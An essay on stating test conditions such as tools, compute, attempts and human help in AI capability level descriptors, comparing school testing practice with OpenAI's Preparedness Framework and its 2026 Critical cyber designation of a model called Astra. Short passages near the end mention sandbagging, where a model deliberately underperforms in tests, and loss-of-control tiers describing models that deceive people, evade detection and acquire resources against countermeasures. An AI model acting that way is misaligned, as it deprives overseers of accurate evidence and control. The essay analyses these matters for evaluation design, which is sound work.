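# Specifying elicitation conditions in AI capability level descriptors

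## Capability levels, elicitation and the problem of unstated test conditions

A capability level descriptor is a short written statement of what a test-taker or system at a given level can do. American schools have reported pupils' results against such descriptors since the 1990s, using names like Basic, Proficient and Advanced. AI companies now use them for their own models. OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to track capabilities that create new risks of severe harm, with two levels called High and Critical. A threshold claim is a statement that a particular AI system has, or has not, reached such a level.

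Threshold claims have consequences. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cited the preliminary evidence about Astra as one reason for more urgent work on monitoring and containment during training.

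The result of an AI capability test depends heavily on how the tester runs it. For example, the model may have a debugger or only a text box, one attempt or fifty, and help from an expert or none. Most of the difficulty with AI capability levels arises when their descriptors don't specify these conditions.

### From a descriptor to a decision

Placing a test-taker or system at a level requires a cut score as well as a descriptor. The cut score is the minimum score that counts as reaching the level. ETS's *Cut Scores Primer*, a guide from the American testing organisation, lists the steps in order as choosing the levels, describing what each one requires, setting provisional cut scores, and then setting the operational ones. In the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the US survey of pupils' attainment, the cut scores for fourth-grade mathematics are 214 for Basic, 249 for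 Proficient and 282 for Advanced, so a pupil who scores 248 is placed at Basic.

Vague wording in a level's definition makes its cut score less objective than it looks. Perie (2007) discussed a dispute over why the share of "Proficient" pupils differed so much between American states. Most of the argument was about how lenient the cut scores were, but Perie pointed out that setting a cut score depends heavily on how the level is defined, so the definition deserves scrutiny first.

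Test designers write several descriptors for the same level because readers have different needs. Egan, Schneider and Ferrara proposed the standard division into types in 2012. *Reporting Achievement Level Descriptors for the National Assessment of Educational Progress* (Michaels, Egan and colleagues, 2018) sets out who uses each type and when it is due.

| Type | What it contains | Main users | When it is due |
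|---|---|---|---|
| Policy descriptor | A general statement of what the level should signify | Policymakers | First; it guides the other three |
| Range descriptor | A detailed account of performance across the whole span of the level | Educators and writers of test tasks | Usually early, before task writing, with revision once the cut scores are final |
| Target descriptor | Performance exactly at the boundary of the level | Panels that set the cut score | After the range descriptor and before the panel's decision |
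| Reporting descriptor | A summary of what those placed at the level showed in the test | The public and others who read the results | After approval of the cut scores |

Confusing the types causes practical problems. NAEP publishes its results alongside sentences about what pupils at each level *should* be able to do. Michaels and colleagues classify these as policy statements because they express an expectation and do not summarise what pupils at the cut score did. They also cite a 2005 finding by Mercado and Egan that descriptors written before the cut scores fail to match descriptors based on those scores.

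OpenAI's High level shows why the target descriptor has to be the most exact of the four. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High in general terms as capability that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and requires safeguards for systems that reach it. This is adequate as a policy descriptor, because an executive can see from it why the level matters, but nobody could use it to set a cut score. The threshold for the framework's AI self-improvement category is more specific. ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, quotes it as an impact equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer". This comes closer to a target descriptor because it gives a point of comparison at the boundary.

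Before a panel could turn that sentence into a number, it would still need to know how much computation each researcher's model gets, whether the model runs inside the company's best internal software or a plain chat window, and how often it may fail before a person has to step in. These details don't change the verdict for a model far above or far below the level, but they determine the verdict for a model near the boundary, which is the kind of model a target descriptor exists to sort.

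### What varies in a test of an AI model

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do on a task. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe the core of a language model as a function that takes in a list of tokens (fragments of words) and returns a score for each possible next token. Someone has to add the procedure that picks a token from those scores, the instructions that precede the user's question, any content filters, and any outside program that runs the code the model writes. Every test therefore measures the model together with whatever has been added to it.

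Elicitation conditions are the tools, scaffold, compute, time, attempts, model variant and human help that a test allows. A scaffold, or harness, is the software that manages a model's prompts, memory, tool calls and sub-agents, which are additional model instances that take on parts of the task. Inference compute is the computation a model uses while working on a task, rather than during training.

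Researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI provide a useful classification of these conditions in *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026). They observe that much AI oversight treats capability as fixed by training, and they name three ways capability grows while the base model stays the same.

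*Inference gain* is improvement from using more computation when the model runs. The model can reason for longer or work along several lines in parallel. Goemans and colleagues cite a technique that brought a small open model, Qwen3-4B, level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. They report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on a series of benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

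*Systems gain* comes from the tools, elaborate prompts and multi-agent scaffolds that engineers build around a model after its standard training. The paper's main example is Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger. It was the first such agent to discover a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the software's maker. These additions cost little compared with training, and anyone can copy a good scaffold once someone publishes it.

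*Asset gain* comes from resources that the original developers and testers lack, such as classified data, government-held expertise or specialised hardware. It is the hardest kind of gain to measure, because a tester who has no access to undisclosed software vulnerabilities, for example, cannot find out what a model would do with them.

The gains also combine. A cyber agent may get its method from its scaffold and use additional compute to search many codebases. Goemans and colleagues conclude that a developer cannot expect to find the upper limit of a model's capabilities before release, and they suggest asking what an actor with given resources could elicit in a given time. They concede that most of the striking demonstrations of systems gain used models at or near the frontier, so the base model still limits what a scaffold can add. This narrows the problem but does not remove it, because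 threshold claims usually concern frontier models.

The taxonomy needs three additions before it can be used to word descriptors, and the first is the model variant. Goemans and colleagues count fine-tuning for a narrow use (further training on selected examples) as a systems gain, but fine-tuning alters the model's parameters, and Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its parameters and architecture. By their criterion, a fine-tuned variant is a different model, and a test of one variant is only indirect evidence about another. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*. They treat a system's name, version and fine-tuning as part of its identity, and its tools, settings and inference budget as part of the operational context of the test.

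Human help is another test condition. Harding and Sharadin note that "an inexperienced programmer can write malware using the model" can be true when "the model can write malware" is false. A descriptor of what a model "enables" covers the model and its user together, so the stated conditions should include the user's abilities.

Scoring rules are another test condition, and testers easily overlook them because they apply after the model has finished. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) works through an invented case with ten tasks and four attempts at each. A model that solves nine tasks on every attempt, and the tenth on none, scores 90 under any rule. If it instead solves each of those nine on only some of the four attempts, it scores 90 when the rule requires one success and 0 when the rule requires four. The format of an answer can also affect the score.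 Harding and Sharadin cite work by Chen and others in which GPT-4 seemed to get worse at a coding task between updates because the scoring had not allowed for a superficial change in how the model laid out its code.

### One model, two verdicts

A descriptor might read, "The system can complete most of the tasks in a professional penetration tester's working week." (A penetration tester breaks into computer systems, with the owner's permission, to find their weaknesses.) Two laboratories could use the same model, scaffold and 40 tasks, with a cut score of 50% and one attempt per task. But the descriptor does not specify inference compute, so each laboratory would pick a budget that seems sensible.

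| | Budget per task | Tasks solved | Score | Verdict at a 50% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A | 200,000 tokens | 14 of 40 | 35% | Has not reached the level |
| Laboratory B | 5 million tokens | 26 of 40 | 65% | Has reached the level |

Neither laboratory has made a mistake or hidden anything. Laboratory A can defend its budget as typical of ordinary use, and Laboratory B can reply that a determined attacker would pay for more. The descriptor gives no reason to prefer either answer. The statement "the system can complete most of the tasks" is neither true nor false until someone specifies the budget.

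Testing on more tasks would make each laboratory's score more precise but would not resolve their disagreement. With 40 tasks, the standard error of each score is about 7.5 percentage points, so a cautious reader might attribute some of the gap to chance. With 4,000 tasks, the standard error would fall to about 0.75 points.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, give the general reason. Classical test theory, the oldest statistical model of human testing, treats an observed score as a true score plus random error:

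φ = θ + ε

The error ε averages zero, so more questions bring the mean score closer to the true one. For AI systems Jo and Wilson propose, for each test item *i*, a longer sum:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

Here s(xᵢ) is the shift due to the phrasing of the item, r(h) the shift due to settings such as sampling temperature (which controls how random the model's word choice is), and g(c) the shift due to context such as the system prompt. The dots stand for further factors, including the token budget. These terms are systematic, meaning they push every score in a test the same way or in a pattern, so averaging over more items does not remove them. Jo and Wilson ask evaluators to state which factors they average over and which they hold fixed. The two laboratories held the token budget fixed at different values, and the descriptor did not rule this out.

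### Having a capability and displaying it

An obvious reply is that Laboratory B is right, since the model evidently had the ability all along and Laboratory A failed to elicit it. This reply relies on a distinction cognitive scientists take from Noam Chomsky, between competence (an underlying ability) and performance (its display on one occasion). Harding and Sharadin give the example of Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He will misjudge some vases in a badly lit room, but nobody would infer that he has lost the ability. Test conditions can similarly obscure what a language model can do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes base models that cannot answer a psychological test in the required format, yet may show the relevant competence in the probabilities they assign to the possible answers.

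A failed test does not prove that a model lacks a capability, and a passed test can also mislead. If a user tells a model to answer 57 to whatever comes next and then asks for 23 + 34, the model's correct answer is not evidence that it can add. Similarly, a model that has memorised the test questions can pass a whole test without having the capability the test is meant to measure.

Harding and Sharadin build both points into a definition. A model is able to do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across many instances of the task whenever it "tries", meaning whenever its output is best explained as directed at X. They offer a behavioural check for trying, which is that the answer should change when a relevant detail changes, such as 23 becoming 24, but not when only the phrasing does. Outputs that fail the check are not counted. Refusals would also be excluded,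 which seems right, because a model that declines a task has given no evidence about whether it could do it.

Because this definition requires success only under "some set of background conditions", one set in which the model reliably succeeds is enough to establish the capability. To establish that the model lacks the capability, a tester would have to rule out every set, including scaffolds that nobody has yet invented and budgets that nobody can afford. This asymmetry is awkward for AI safety because the claim that lets a company release a model without extra safeguards is normally that the model lacks a capability.

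Other recent definitions avoid the asymmetry but have other drawbacks. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present when average performance, over a range of questions and a range of prompts, stays significantly above a baseline. A model that succeeds with only one prompt in a hundred has the capability by Harding and Sharadin's definition but probably lacks it by this one. An average suits a company that wants to know what ordinary customers will get, but it is a poor guide to misuse, because an attacker needs only one working prompt and can share it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) classifies tasks by the model's probability of success within a compute budget, as effectively impossible, reliably solvable, or in an unstable region between the two. On that view, the two laboratories measured different quantities, and anyone who believes that B uncovered the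 "real" capability is implicitly choosing B's budget.

A threshold can be usable before philosophers settle which definition is correct. Harding and Sharadin themselves allow for narrower claims about a particular deployment, in which the evaluator states which conditions stay fixed and which may vary. For a chatbot on a website, for example, the user can change only the prompt. A descriptor can do the same by specifying its condition set, meaning all the elicitation conditions under which testers are to judge the claim. "Some set of background conditions" then means some set from a limited list, so evidence can support a finding that the capability is absent.

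Naming the condition set also distinguishes two gaps that the invented example does not separate. The 30-point gap between the laboratories comes from different test conditions, and neither laboratory is at fault. The other gap is the elicitation shortfall, the difference between the score a test obtained and the best score obtainable within the condition set. Suppose the descriptor had fixed the budget at 200,000 tokens and left the scaffold free, and a better scaffold would have raised Laboratory A's score from 35% to 45%. The shortfall would be ten points, and A would still have been right to place the model below the 50% threshold. If the better scaffold would have added twenty points, A would have placed the model below the threshold when it belonged above.

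## How descriptors of human performance handle test conditions

Descriptors for pupils seldom state test conditions, because the testing organisation sets these out in a separate administration manual. The manual fixes the time limit, the materials and the help that each test-taker may have. NAEP's Basic descriptor for fourth-grade mathematics can refer to "simple computations with whole numbers" without giving a time limit because every pupil in the survey works under the same rules, with some exceptions for disability and language.

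### The administration manual

The main guidance on these rules is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which testers call the Standards. Three American professional bodies publish it jointly: AERA for educational researchers, APA for psychologists, and NCME for specialists in educational measurement. Camara (2014), in a briefing with the same title, traces the guidance back to 1954 and reports that nearly all American state assessment programmes cite it. The 2014 edition is current, and a joint committee announced in AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) is revising it.

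The Standards require clear instructions for whoever runs a test. Tindal (2025), in *Rethinking “Standardization” for NAEP to Increase Equity and Access*, lists what the instructions must cover, including time limits, question format and device use. School districts add their own rules. In Miami-Dade County Public Schools, only trained and certificated staff may run a test. They must follow the script strictly and account for all the materials, and they may not test their own family members.

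There are good reasons to keep test conditions out of the descriptor. Perie, Hess and Gong (2008), in *Writing Performance Level Descriptors*, advise that a descriptor should be specific enough for a teacher to picture the behaviour and general enough to fit several forms and formats of the test. A descriptor that included a time limit would need rewriting whenever the format changed. NAEP has benefited from the separation. Michaels and colleagues noted in 2018 that its fourth-grade mathematics descriptors had not changed since 1993. In that time NAEP had begun offering special arrangements for disabled pupils and, in 2017, had moved the test from paper to tablets.

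Even NAEP, a national survey with one owner and one manual, has trouble keeping its test conditions constant for a decade. When it moved to tablets, it ran a bridge study to estimate the effect of the new format, so that analysts could still compare results from before and after the change. Then the tablets began to break down, and the manufacturer stopped making them. According to Tindal, replacing thousands of devices for each round cost too much to sustain, and NAEP is now considering a test that runs on any device.

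The manual also simplifies the statistics. AERA's *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* (2014), a chapter of the Standards, classifies variation in a person's scores as measurement error if it does not fit the definition of what the test measures. Treating that variation as random works tolerably well for pupils because the manual has already removed most of the systematic differences between sittings. By the NCME glossary's definition, two versions of a test are interchangeable only if testers give them "under the same conditions using the same directions".

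According to *Comparability of Individual Students' Scores on the "Same Test"* (2020), pupils in large school programmes who take "the same test" may answer different questions under different conditions. The chapter therefore examines whether their scores are comparable enough for a particular use. A difference too small to matter in a national average might still decide whether one pupil passes.

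### Accommodations and modifications

Uniform rules can distort a score as well as protect it. NCME's *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities* (2025) gives the example of a pupil who cannot see the page and would do badly in a printed history exam however much history she knows. Her school provides someone to read the questions aloud. In another example, a law graduate with a brain injury that affects his motor control takes the bar exam on a laptop. The examiners want to know whether he is qualified to practise law, which does not depend on his handwriting.

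Testers call the knowledge or skill they want to measure the construct. An accommodation changes the test conditions but not the construct, so the score remains comparable with everyone else's. A modification changes the construct, so the score may not be comparable. Camara and his fellow presenters gave these definitions for the 2014 Standards.

Whether a change in conditions alters what is measured depends on the test. NAEP allows a person or a computer to read mathematics questions aloud to a pupil, but not reading questions, because that would turn a test of reading into a test of listening. Similarly, a calculator changes little about what is measured when the question is about choosing the right method, but a great deal when the question is 47 × 86. Anyone classifying a change in conditions must therefore first state what the test measures. The Standards accordingly ask test developers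 to be clear about the construct, the purpose of the scores and the people who will take the test.

They also name two ways a test can fail to measure its construct. The score may reflect something irrelevant, such as eyesight in a history exam, or the test may leave out part of the construct, as a driving test held entirely in a car park would. Accommodations address the first problem, but if they go too far, they cause the second.

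Testing programmes sort changes to test conditions less carefully than the definitions suggest, and Tindal complains that they pay little attention to criteria when doing so. NAEP lists an individual testing session as a feature open to all pupils and a separate location as an accommodation, although it is hard to see how a pupil could have the first without the second. Dembitzer and Kettler argue for rethinking the two-way division itself in light of changes in theory, practice and research.

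### The differential boost hypothesis

Researchers have proposed an empirical test for telling accommodations from modifications. If a change removes an obstacle that only some people face, it should help those people and do little for anyone else. To check this, a researcher tests both groups with and without the change and compares the gains:

D = (T₁ − T₀) − (O₁ − O₀)

T is the average score of the target group, the people the change is meant for, and O is the average score of the others. The subscript 1 marks scores with the change, and 0 marks scores under standard conditions. The strict version, usually called the interaction hypothesis, requires that the target group gain and the others not. The differential boost version requires only that D be greater than zero. The figures below are invented.

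| Target group, standard time → extra time | Others, standard time → extra time | D | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 → 52 | 60 → 60 | 12 | Passes both versions |
| 40 → 52 | 60 → 65 | 7 | Passes the differential boost version only |
| 40 → 52 | 60 → 72 | 0 | Fails both versions |

In the last row, the time limit lowered everyone's scores, so the test was partly measuring speed. Extra time for only one group would give that group an advantage. If the test is not meant to measure speed, a longer limit for everyone is the better remedy.

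Extended time is among the most common accommodations, and the evidence on it is mixed. Sireci, Scarpati and Li (2005), in *Test Accommodations for Students With Disabilities*, reviewed the experimental literature and found that extra time tended to raise scores for pupils with and without disabilities, with larger gains for those with disabilities. They concluded that the strict requirement that only pupils with disabilities gain needed qualification, and that a larger gain for those pupils should be enough. A 2004 review of mathematics tests by Tindal and Ketterlin-Geller was less encouraging. As Tindal summarises it, extra time may not help pupils with disabilities more than others, and the result depends more on the particular questions and the pupil's skills than on the disability.

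Studies that used NAEP material found mixed effects from changing test conditions. Abedi and colleagues gave eighth-graders mathematics questions under different conditions to find out what helped pupils who were still learning English. Extra time raised the whole sample's scores by one point, and extra time with a glossary raised them by two. Simplifying the English of the questions was the change that narrowed the gap between the learners and the rest. In related work, a glossary had no overall effect under the standard time limit but helped all pupils when combined with extra time, presumably because looking words up takes time. Tam (2020) compared matched samples of disabled pupils and found that extra time appeared to help in fourth grade but not in eighth.

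So extended time often helps people it wasn't intended for, which makes it a doubtful accommodation on any test with a tight time limit. The differential boost test can also mislead, because outside an experiment schools choose who receives the help, and they choose pupils who are struggling. Ricci (2015) found that fourth-graders who had the read-aloud accommodation scored far below classmates without it, whether or not those classmates had disabilities, with effect sizes between −0.46 and −1.02 in three states. The gap is much more likely to exist because weaker readers received the help than because the help did so much harm. A ceiling effect can mislead in the other direction. If the comparison group already answers nearly everything correctly, it has no room to gain, and D will be positive whatever the change does to the construct.

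### Descriptors that state their conditions

Some descriptors of human performance state conditions even though a manual or an examiner can supply them. They tend to do so when the condition helps distinguish adjacent levels, or when a reader would otherwise take the claim to be broader than it is.

Michaels and colleagues show that NAEP's fourth-grade mathematics descriptors expect pupils at all three levels to be able to use four-function calculators, rulers and geometric shapes. At Basic they do so "though not always accurately", at Proficient "appropriately", and at Advanced with mastery. Naming the tools makes tool use part of the construct, so a reader knows the claim isn't about mental arithmetic alone. The descriptors don't specify when pupils may use a calculator, so NAEP has to specify that elsewhere. It also lists a calculator version of the test among its accommodations for disabled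 pupils.

In NAEP's eighth-grade descriptors for technology and engineering, pupils should be able to contribute to teams "(assessed virtually)". The bracketed condition keeps readers from assuming that anyone watched these pupils work with real classmates. Perie and colleagues give the general rule that a descriptor should not include "conducts controlled experiments" if the test gives pupils no chance to conduct one.

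The Council of Europe's *Common European Framework of Reference for Languages* (2001) is the richest source of stated conditions. It describes what language learners can do at six levels, from A1 (beginner) to C2 (most advanced). An A1 speaker can interact in a simple way "provided the other person talks slowly and clearly and is prepared to help". A B2 reader can understand specialised articles outside their field "provided he/she can use a dictionary occasionally". A C1 reader can understand long, complex texts in detail "provided he/she can reread difficult sections". These clauses cover human help, a tool and repeated attempts, three of the conditions that matter most in tests of AI systems.

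The clauses allow the framework's statements about people with limited ability to be both positive and true. The A1 statement would be false for most beginners without its condition, from which an employer or a teacher can learn what the beginner needs in order to cope. The conditions also help to mark the levels, because learners rely less on helpful circumstances as their ability rises. An A1 speaker depends on a patient partner, whereas a C2 listener can understand any native speaker "given an opportunity to adjust to a non-standard accent or dialect".

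This makes the framework less precise. It does not define "slowly", and two examiners could disagree about how many dictionary searches count as occasional. Longer clauses would help, but the framework's guidance on writing descriptors reports that teachers tended to reject or split descriptors longer than about two lines. An examining body that uses the scales has to supply the missing detail in its own manual.

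The Common Core State Standards (2010), which set out what pupils in many American states should learn each year, use a condition to separate one year from the next. The kindergarten reading standard is "With prompting and support, ask and answer questions about key details in a text." The first-grade standard is the same sentence without its first four words, so the only expected progress is doing the task without help. These are year-end expectations, not level descriptors for a test, but they show that a condition alone can distinguish two levels. They also show the risk of not specifying the amount of help, since one teacher may prompt by repeating the question and another by pointing to the sentence that contains the answer.

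American states met the same problem when they wrote descriptors for pupils with significant cognitive disabilities. Perie and colleagues report that many states described the support the pupil needed, the independence required or how far the pupil could generalise a skill. They accept this, but insist that the levels must also differ in content. Otherwise, a pupil could move from the bottom level to the top by needing less and less help with a task that never got harder.

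The US Army goes furthest, with training documents that describe each task under separate headings for task, conditions and standards. The American services share a definition of conditions as the variables of a situation that "may affect performance", such as equipment, terrain, light and enemy activity. For example, a soldier putting on a protective mask starts with the mask in its carrier and has nine seconds. This layout resembles the instructional objectives that the training specialist Robert Mager recommended in the 1960s, which combined a performance, its conditions and a criterion.

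A separate heading for conditions makes an omission visible, because an author who forgets them leaves a blank space. It also lets the Army tie ratings to conditions. To earn the top rating under the Army's evaluation scheme, a unit has to do the task at night, in a changing situation and in front of outside evaluators, so a good performance in daylight against a static situation is not enough. The drawback is that each result is narrow. A soldier who has met the standard with one type of mask has not shown that they can meet it with another, and the Army needs a very large library of task sheets to cover what soldiers do.

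### Typical and maximum performance

A descriptor that fixes the tools and the time still does not specify how hard the test-taker tries. The American psychologist Lee Cronbach distinguished tests of maximum performance, which show how well people do at their best, from tests of typical performance, which show what they usually do. A mathematics exam tests maximum performance, while a personality questionnaire tests typical performance.

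Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli (1988), in *Relations Between Measures of Typical and Maximum Job Performance*, applied the distinction to work. They argued that a measurement captures maximum performance when people know they are being evaluated, accept an instruction to do their best, and work for a short enough time to keep up the effort. They then compared typical and maximum speed in well over a thousand supermarket cashiers. They took typical speed from several weeks of checkout records, and measured maximum speed by telling the cashiers to do their best and timing them on standard trolleys of goods. The correlation between the two was only 0.14 among new cashiers and 0.32 among experienced ones, so a cashier's speed on the test gave limited information about their usual speed. A 2012 meta-analysis by Beus and Whitman put the average correlation across studies at about 0.4.

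Descriptors often blur the distinction between maximum and habitual performance. "Can" suggests a maximum, while a word such as "consistently", which NAEP uses for its Proficient level in mathematics, suggests a habit. NAEP does not measure either very well. It tests pupils only once, so it cannot show what they do habitually, and it gives them no individual results, so some have little reason to try. Whoever writes a descriptor has to decide which kind of performance the claim is about, and the test conditions have to fit that decision.

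### What carries over to AI systems

Tests of AI models also need to begin with the construct, much as tests of people do. Giving a model a debugger is appropriate if the descriptor concerns the work of a professional security researcher, who would routinely use one, but it changes the construct if the descriptor concerns what the model can work out from source code alone. Other interventions look more like providing a reader for the blind pupil. For example, correcting a scoring script that rejects a right answer because of its layout removes an obstacle unrelated to the skill.

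The distinction between typical and maximum performance also applies to AI. Claims about what ordinary customers will get concern typical performance, while claims about misuse concern something nearer the maximum. The cashier example is a reason not to infer one from the other.

The differential boost test is harder to transfer from human testing to AI testing because it depends on a comparison group for whom the standard conditions are already fair, and AI testing has no such group. If a new scaffold raises one model's score by 30 points and another's by 5, the difference in gains cannot show whether the scaffold removed an obstacle the first model faced or did part of the task for it.

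School tests can leave their conditions to an administration manual, but this works for AI evaluations only where one body controls the test. When several companies apply similar descriptors with their own procedures, they have no shared manual, so the descriptor itself has to state those conditions.

A deeper difference is that a pupil is clearly separate from the test conditions. She brings her own memory and skills, while the calculator, the dictionary and the person reading aloud belong to the test. Changing the conditions affects her score, sometimes a good deal, but only within limits. Extra time raised the scores of Abedi's eighth-graders by one point, and no amount of extra time would have enabled them to pass the bar exam. Because of these limits, it is reasonable to attribute a level to the pupil herself and leave the conditions in a manual.

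For an AI system, the boundary between the test-taker and the test is unclear. A company may sell a model with web search, stored notes from earlier sessions and a program for running code. A tester could count all three as part of the system, or treat them as aids and remove them. Sub-agents raise the same problem, because a model that divides a task among forty copies of itself may be working as its developer intended, whereas a pupil who passes her questions to forty classmates has broken the rules.

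The terms accommodation and modification alone cannot settle what counts as the AI system being tested, because both apply to cases where the test taker is already known. A descriptor for a model and a descriptor for a complete product could use identical words about finding software flaws and still require different tests. Anyone writing an AI descriptor therefore has to state which components make up the system before deciding which tools, how much time and what help to allow it.

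## What current AI capability thresholds say about test conditions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does not specify what the tested system includes. It defines its cybersecurity category as an ability of "an AI model" and its self-improvement category as an ability of "an AI system". Within the thresholds, one clause refers to a "tool-augmented model", another to a model that "can be connected to tools and equipment", and most of the others to just "the model". "The model" could mean the model alone or the model together with the software that OpenAI normally runs around it.

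Other companies' thresholds are similarly uneven. They usually state who is using the model, but they leave the scaffold and model variant to a separate testing policy and almost never give a figure for compute, time or attempts.

### OpenAI's thresholds

The 2025 framework has a High and a Critical threshold for each of three categories. The thresholds are most explicit about the help a model gives people. To reach High in biology and chemistry, a model must meaningfully help "novice" actors, which OpenAI defines as people with a basic relevant technical background, create known threats. These novices are compared with people who have unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The descriptor therefore specifies the comparison group's tools more clearly than the model's.

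A model can reach the Critical threshold in the same category in two ways. It can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, when connected to equipment, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention. These need different tests because only the first involves a person working with the model.

The Critical threshold for cybersecurity also has two alternatives. Under the first, a "tool-augmented" model finds unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems and writes working exploits for them, all "without human intervention". Under the second, the model devises and carries out new attack strategies from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal".

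"Without human intervention" limits what people do during the task, while "only a high level desired goal" limits what they tell the model beforehand. If an engineer gives a model a 20-page plan of attack and then goes home, the model works without intervention but has much more than a high-level goal. If she instead gives it a one-line goal and restarts it twice during the night when it gets stuck, it has only a high-level goal but works with intervention. A tester has to decide which alternative is under test before deciding what the engineer may do.

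The term "tool-augmented" is useful mainly because it rules out tests that give the model only a text box. But it doesn't distinguish a debugger from a commercial scanner that finds most of the flaws by itself. The second alternative omits the term, presumably by accident, since nobody can attack a network without tools.

None of the thresholds sets a limit on computation, time or attempts for a test task, and none gives a success rate. One of the two definitions of the Critical threshold for self-improvement does include numbers. It requires a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. But this measures the result, and a tester could not use it to decide how long a single test should run.

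### What OpenAI leaves to its testing policy

Most of the missing conditions are in a separate part of the framework on measuring capabilities. There, OpenAI aims to approximate everything the adversary in its threat model could get out of the model. It uses the highest-capability system settings and the best available scaffolds. It also tests a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, which may mean preparing a separate variant. The conditions should match the access OpenAI plans to give, so testers would fine-tune the model if the company intended to release its weights, the numerical parameters needed to run or retrain it.

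In effect, this defines the test conditions by an imagined attacker, which works as long as the threat model makes clear who the attacker is. The framework does so for the High threshold in biology, where it describes novices and non-state groups. For the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, it refers only to "unilateral actors", which could cover both a criminal gang with $20,000 to spend on computing and a state agency with $20 million. The highest system settings don't determine how much computing a test should use, because a tester can use them for one attempt or for a thousand.

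The framework also has something close to a cut score. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, and treats a score that meets one as a sign that the model may have reached a level. The framework does not include the threshold scores. The Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and may find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive" such as expert attack exercises or a laboratory study. The group uses "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so a score above the indicative threshold does not decide the level.

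A score below the threshold is harder to interpret. OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because scaffolds and techniques keep improving. A low score therefore doesn't show that the model is below the threshold unless the tester also estimates how much capability the elicitation missed. Yet under the framework, the group can conclude from low automated scores that a model lacks the capability, and recommend no further action. Assessors are supposed to take the uncertainty into account, but the framework sets no margin for it.

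OpenAI is stricter about sandbagging, where a model performs worse in a test than it would in real conditions. If its elicitation cannot overcome sandbagging, the company plans to use a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored. Concluding that a model lacks a capability requires an upper bound even when the model is not sandbagging.

### The Frontier Governance Framework and the promised rewrite

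In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. It borrows heavily from the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI says is still the foundation of its approach. The new framework sorts risks into three tiers. In cyber offence, Tier 3 repeats the Critical threshold and keeps the words "tool-augmented". Tier 2 follows the High threshold but adds a user, since the model must now provide "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". This narrows the range of suitable tests, because a small organisation has a limited budget and few experts, although the tier does not specify either limit.

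The tiers for loss of control use test conditions to separate one level from the next, as the European language framework does. A Tier 1 model shows basic awareness of its situation "when elicited" and deceives people only in "narrow, highly prompted scenarios". A Tier 2 model reliably evades detection across a variety of evaluation methods. Tier 3 examples include a model that can acquire resources "against active countermeasures". As the tier rises, the model needs less prompting and copes with more opposition. If a tester saw deception after using a heavily leading prompt, that would be evidence for Tier 1 only. OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory, but it states their test conditions better than those of its more established tiers.

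The passage on evaluation is less specific than its 2025 counterpart. OpenAI repeats that elicitation gives a lower bound but omits the list of system settings, low-refusal variants and scaffolds. It also says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This sensible precaution makes up for some of the vagueness in the thresholds by assigning the higher level when there is doubt. But whether a tester can rule out a crossing still depends on which budgets and scaffolds the tester has to consider.

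OpenAI promised a more thorough revision in its 18 August 2026 statement on pacing model development, where it undertook to "evolve" the *Preparedness Framework* to better reflect future models and the environments in which they operate. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company was rewriting the document, most of which dated back to 2023. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by the end of November. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, organises the company's safeguards by stage, from research to external deployment.

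In its 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. But it declared its first Critical model on 1 September, still under the 2025 text.

### The Critical cyber threshold in use

That model was Astra. OpenAI had announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and 25 days later it concluded that Astra met the threshold. The wording of the threshold changed between those dates, and the table shows the change to the threshold's first alternative.

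| Text | Tools | Human help | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework, April 2025 | "tool-augmented" | "without human intervention" | "many hardened real-world critical systems" |
| Statement of 7 August 2026 | Not mentioned | "without human intervention" | "many hardened real-world critical systems" |
| Designation of 1 September, opening summary | "with the right tools and access" | "without a person guiding each step" | "many well-protected systems" |
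| Designation of 1 September, restated threshold | Not mentioned | "without human intervention" | "many hardened real-world critical systems" |

OpenAI probably left the words out to shorten the statement for a general audience, and nothing suggests that it changed its tests to match. But someone who read only the August statement could conclude that the claim was about the model without tools.

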